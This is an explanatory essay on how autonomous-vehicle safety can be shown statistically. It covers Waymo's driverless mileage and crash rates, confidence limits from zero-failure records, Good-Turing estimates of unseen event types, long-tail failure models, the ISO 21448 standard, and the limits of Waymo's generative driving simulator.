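By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had passed 220 million by March, according to Quartz (2026), and at the pace between those dates they would cover 275 million miles in less than a year and a half. Kalra and Paddock were still right about testing before release, because Waymo drove these miles while running a public taxi service.

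Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths at the national rate. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. It does count crashes in which someone was killed or seriously injured, and its figures imply about 58 of these for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, and about three for its own cars. With three failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 7.75/n instead of 3/n. This gives 0.029 crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate.

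In three cities, Waymo reports no crashes of this severity, so the 3/n rule applies directly.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Crashes expected from human drivers | Upper limit for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers there. The Atlanta record alone is not strong evidence, because average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of going the same distance without a serious crash. Anyone who trusts the Atlanta cars because of the Los Angeles record is assuming that the policy transfers between the two cities. Waymo's record covers no city with much snow, and its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

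### When miles are not separate trials

The rule also requires the car and its surroundings to stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the RAND calculation assumes no change in the system or in how people use it. Waymo updates its software often, and one update caused its cars to start passing stopped school buses. Strictly, the mileage count should restart with each version. Waymo combines miles from different versions because each version alone has too few for a reliable comparison.

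Some evidence supports combining miles driven before and after updates. A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer with injured cyclists. At 271.3 million miles, most of them driven after the first 56.7 million, the reductions were 93% and 86%. The updates have therefore not made the cars much worse on average, but a fault that appears only beside school buses may not show up in an average.

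Cars that run the same software are not independent of one another either. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman on this. If a power cut affects a whole city, a thousand cars there provide closer to one trial than a thousand, so for failures of this kind it makes more sense to count days than miles. Three years without a city-wide failure supports only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the average rate is at most about one a year, however many cars the fleet has.

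### Types of event not yet seen

An engineer may also want to know how often the car will meet something new, whether or not it copes. Statisticians call the total probability of all types of event that have not yet occurred the missing mass. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of recorded events and f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. If a log contains 10,000 events and 400 types that occur once, the estimate is 4%.

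This works because each event in the log can be treated as if it came after all the others. It would have been new only if no other event shared its type, which is true of 400 of the 10,000 events, so the next event should be new about 4% of the time. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of this estimate is never more than about 0.62/n, where n is the number of events. For 10,000 events, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points.

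This estimate can be used for ε, the share of unfamiliar trips, which limits how much a policy's average return can fall. In this example, the engineer can expect about four of the next hundred events to be of new types, though she can't tell what those types will be.

The estimate also depends on how she sorts events into types. If she uses broad types such as "vehicle blocking the lane", she will soon have seen them all. With types as specific as "blue van blocking the lane at dusk in light rain", almost every event will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. Ten features with five possible values each give nearly ten million types.

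In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measure this effect in data from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. The 1,533 recordings covered 14 activities, such as walking. When they also distinguished the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, the recordings contained 78 states. With a still finer description, states with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of the data. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Both figures leave out states that never appeared in the data, because they took each state's probability to be its share of the data.

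A useful description would put two events in different types only if the car should respond to them differently. The colour of a van rarely matters, but whether a stop sign is fixed in the ground or held by a construction worker matters a great deal. The car should stop at a fixed sign and go when the way is clear, but at a hand-held sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* uses this example to show that a new situation can consist entirely of familiar things. An engineer who had never thought of the difference would record both as "person beside stop sign", and her estimate of the missing mass would be too low.

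### A long tail of rare types

Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that testing a self-driving car on the road and fixing each failure may never make it acceptably safe. Whether it does depends on how the probability of a surprise is divided among types of surprise.

In two hypothetical worlds, a car at first mishandles something once every 10,000 miles. In one, ten types of event cause all the failures, each occurring once every 100,000 miles. In the other, 100,000 types cause them, each occurring once every billion miles. Engineers permanently fix each type after it first occurs. The table shows how many failures per million miles remain on average.

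| Miles driven | Ten types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 99.99 |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 99.9 |
| 100 million | 0 | 90 |
| 1 billion | 0 | 37 |

After a million miles, the engineers in the first world have fixed almost every type of failure. The engineers in the second have fixed about 100 types and can hardly measure the improvement. After 100 million miles and about 9,500 fixes, their car still fails 90% as often as it did at the start.

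Some types of event on real roads are presumably common and others rare. Suppose the k-th most common type has a probability proportional to 1/k². The missing mass is then roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of events, so reducing it from 4% to 1% takes 16 times as many events. If the probabilities fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/k^1.25, the same reduction takes about a thousand times as many. An engineer who has logged 10,000 events would need 160,000 in the first case and about ten million in the second.

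Rare types may also be the most harmful. Koopman compares them to lottery prizes. The grand prize is the main reason people play Powerball, but the odds of winning it are about one in 292 million, so a record of a million tickets is unlikely to include a winner. The missing mass counts harmless and fatal types equally. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by the harm it could cause, but nobody can assign such a weight to a type they have not thought of.

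Rare new situations do not necessarily lead to crashes, however. A car that has never encountered a sofa in the road can still steer round it as it would any large obstacle. Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars could not handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. This is a good reply to anyone who treats every unfamiliar event as a failure, but it is weaker against a concern about very rare disasters, since 271 million miles of driving would probably not include a type that occurs once in a billion miles.

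Koopman's recent version of the argument is harder to test. He defines an edge case as anything missing from a car's training data or too thinly represented in it, and says that any car that makes a mistake has by definition met one, unless its equipment is defective. On this definition, counting mistakes cannot show whether rare situations cause them. He thinks developers need to catch only enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, but that they are easily a decade from doing so, if it is possible at all. Until then, he expects robotaxis to depend on remote staff.

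The table is also based on the assumption that every fix works. Koopman doubts this, and Waymo's trouble with school buses supports his view. If some fixes fail, progress will be slower in both worlds.

### When the world adds new types

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every event is an independent draw from one unchanging set of probabilities, so it accounts for types missing from the log only if they already had some chance of occurring. Before any company launched shared electric scooters, the chance of encountering one in a city's traffic was zero. If scooters then made up 3% of events, an engineer who had recently estimated that 4% of events would be of unseen types would find about 7% unfamiliar. A larger sample of the old traffic would not have helped her, because it would have contained no shared scooters.

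The continual appearance of new types also limits what retraining can achieve. Suppose the types that first appear each month account for 0.1% of events, and a company takes six months to notice a new type, train for it and update its cars. The cars will then always be unprepared for about 0.6% of events. A company with a larger fleet will notice new types sooner, but training for them and updating the cars will take just as long.

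Events that occur in clusters cause a different error. On the day of the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals because of one fire. In a log, these crossings would look like 7,000 separate examples of a familiar type. They add to n without adding to f₁, so the estimate of the missing mass falls even though Waymo has learned about only one blackout.

An engineer can check for such problems by estimating the missing mass from last year's log and then counting how many of the next thousand events are of new types. If she predicted 40 and finds 70, the world has probably changed or her events were not independent. The check can detect a change only after it has happened, but she at least learns not to rely on the old estimate.

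### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), gives carmakers a procedure for deciding when they have tested enough. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example because a camera misreads a road sign or the designers' specification left something out. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), a United Nations regulation requires those who assess automated lane-keeping systems to be competent in the standard. German rules accept compliance with it as proof that a safety assessment is up to date.

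The standard sorts scenarios into four areas.

| | Car behaves safely | Car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the designers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the designers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario can move between areas. Putze and colleagues give the example of a sheet of ice sliding off the roof of a lorry and endangering a car that is following at its normal distance. The scenario is in area 3 until the designers think of it, and then it moves to area 2. If they make the car keep further back, the scenario moves to area 1.

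The standard requires designers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that, for unknown scenarios, designers must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough. The recommended methods include exploring real roads and running long-term fleet tests. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring the cars once customers are using them.

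The worked example in the standard concerns automatic emergency braking. If such a system brakes for no reason, the car behind may hit it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out the calculation. The designer chooses an acceptable rate A, based on how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions, and a probability α of wrongly passing an unsafe system. The car must then cover a distance of

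−ln(α)/A

without braking for no reason. With α at 5%, this is 3/A, the same rule that Kalra and Paddock used. If the acceptable rate is one in two million kilometres, the car has to drive six million. If it brakes for no reason before then, it has failed. The company cannot simply add more kilometres to the test, because a company that kept driving until its record looked good enough would pass unsafe cars too often.

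Designers can shorten the test by making further assumptions. If only one unnecessary braking in 20 would lead to a collision, they can accept 20 times as many brakings, and the required distance falls to 300,000 kilometres. The result is only as reliable as the one-in-20 figure. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the distance, including simulated road tests, and found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them. They concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

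ISO 21448 requires tests to cover unknown scenarios sufficiently, but the main difficulty remains, because a designer has no list of those scenarios to check her test routes against. The best she can do is drive where and when customers will. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. Putze and colleagues found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its central terms depend on that phrase. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that industry safety standards emphasise specifically identified hazards, while driverless cars work in an open world. ISO 21448 partly answers this objection by treating unknown hazards as a separate area, but it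 requires the same statistical evidence that fails when the world changes.

### What simulated miles add

Designers who know which events are dangerous can test a car with far fewer simulated encounters. DNV, a Norwegian safety-assurance company, points out that random tests may consist almost entirely of safe cases. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently once in every 100,000 encounters, and a driverless car then hits it 2% of the time. A simulator that produced encounters at random would need an average of five million to generate one crash. If every encounter began with violent braking, it would need an average of only 50. The engineer could then multiply the 2% by one in 100,000 to get the real crash rate.

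To make this correction, she has to know how often violent braking occurs on real roads. She cannot make the same correction for an event that is not on her list.

Nor can she treat simulated miles as real ones. Suppose a car drives n simulated miles without a failure, and the simulator is perfect except that it leaves out some events. If a share ε of real miles contains one of these events, the upper limit on the real failure rate is about

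3/n + ε

A billion simulated miles reduce the first term to three failures per billion miles. But if one real mile in ten million contains something missing from the simulator, the second term, ε, is 100 per billion, and more simulated miles won't reduce it. The actual failure rate may be much lower, since the car may handle many of the missing events. Simulating more kinds of event can reduce ε.

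### Rendering an elephant

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator that does this, the Waymo World Model. This neural network generates the images a car's cameras would record and the distances its lidar would measure with laser pulses. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained the model further to turn what it had learned from video into lidar readings.

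Engineers can change how the simulated car drives, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead when it gave way. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic signals and other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur and an elephant in the road. The simulator can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a scene as a Waymo car would perceive it.

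Waymo's simulator can probably show situations that its fleet has never met. According to Waymo, most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own driving data, so they can show little that its cars have not met. Waymo's is built on Genie 3, which learned from videos that other people filmed for other reasons, so an event can be missing from hundreds of millions of miles of driving and still be available to the simulator. It also improves on programs that generate training levels from a fixed set of parts, because nobody has to build an object, such as an elephant, before requesting it.

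A simulator like this could help most when there are many types of rare event. In the world with 100,000 rare types, a fleet would need to drive more than 100 million miles to encounter 10,000 of them. Engineers who thought of 10,000 and simulated them accurately could make the same progress before any car met one. But a person or a language model still has to request each scene, as Waymo's engineers did with the elephant that was missing from their driving data.

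Waymo's failures on the road have also been less exotic than its examples. Most of its recalls concerned ordinary hazards such as school buses and construction zones. Simulating the view from a single car, however realistically, would not have revealed the backlog of requests in the San Francisco blackout.

Even when someone requests a scene, the simulation may get important details wrong. A model can learn from videos what a flooded street looks like without learning how deep the water is or when it will carry a car away. If it has never had lidar readings from a real elephant, it has to infer them from other objects. The elephant may move unrealistically, or other simulated drivers may react to it as they would to a parked lorry. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, though it has developed a more efficient version of its model for them. Details of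 appearance can matter too, as they did for OpenAI's robot hand.

Finally, a simulator can depict an event without specifying how the car should respond. This may not matter much for an elephant, because a car rewarded for making progress without hitting anything would learn to slow down and keep its distance. But a car approaching a tornado might do best to turn round, shelter or keep going, depending on where the tornado is heading. At a rolling roadblock, overtaking the police car might cause no collision in the simulator and so earn a high reward. Somebody has to know that the car should stay behind, and design the reward accordingly.

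Waymo published its simulated flood about two months before its car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, which shows that being able to simulate a type of event does not mean the cars are ready for it. The incident does not prove that training on generated floods is useless, because Waymo has not said how much of that training the car's software had received.

Waymo says the simulator prepares its cars for rare situations. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The announcement is therefore good evidence that the model can produce striking scenes, but not that cars trained on them drive better.

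Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about dangers that people already face on the road, and Waymo got it without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. But human crashes cannot include failures that only driverless cars have, such as stopping in traffic to wait for a remote answer.

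A direct test of training on generated scenes would compare two copies of the same driving policy. Engineers would remove every real flood from the training data of both, then train one copy on generated floods and give the other the same amount of ordinary simulated driving. They would test both on reconstructions of real floods the fleet had recorded. If the flood-trained copy did better, it would have learned something from the generated scenes that holds outside the simulator. The engineers could then test both copies on a hazard neither had trained on, such as a landslide, to see whether practice with floods had made the flood-trained copy more careful in general.
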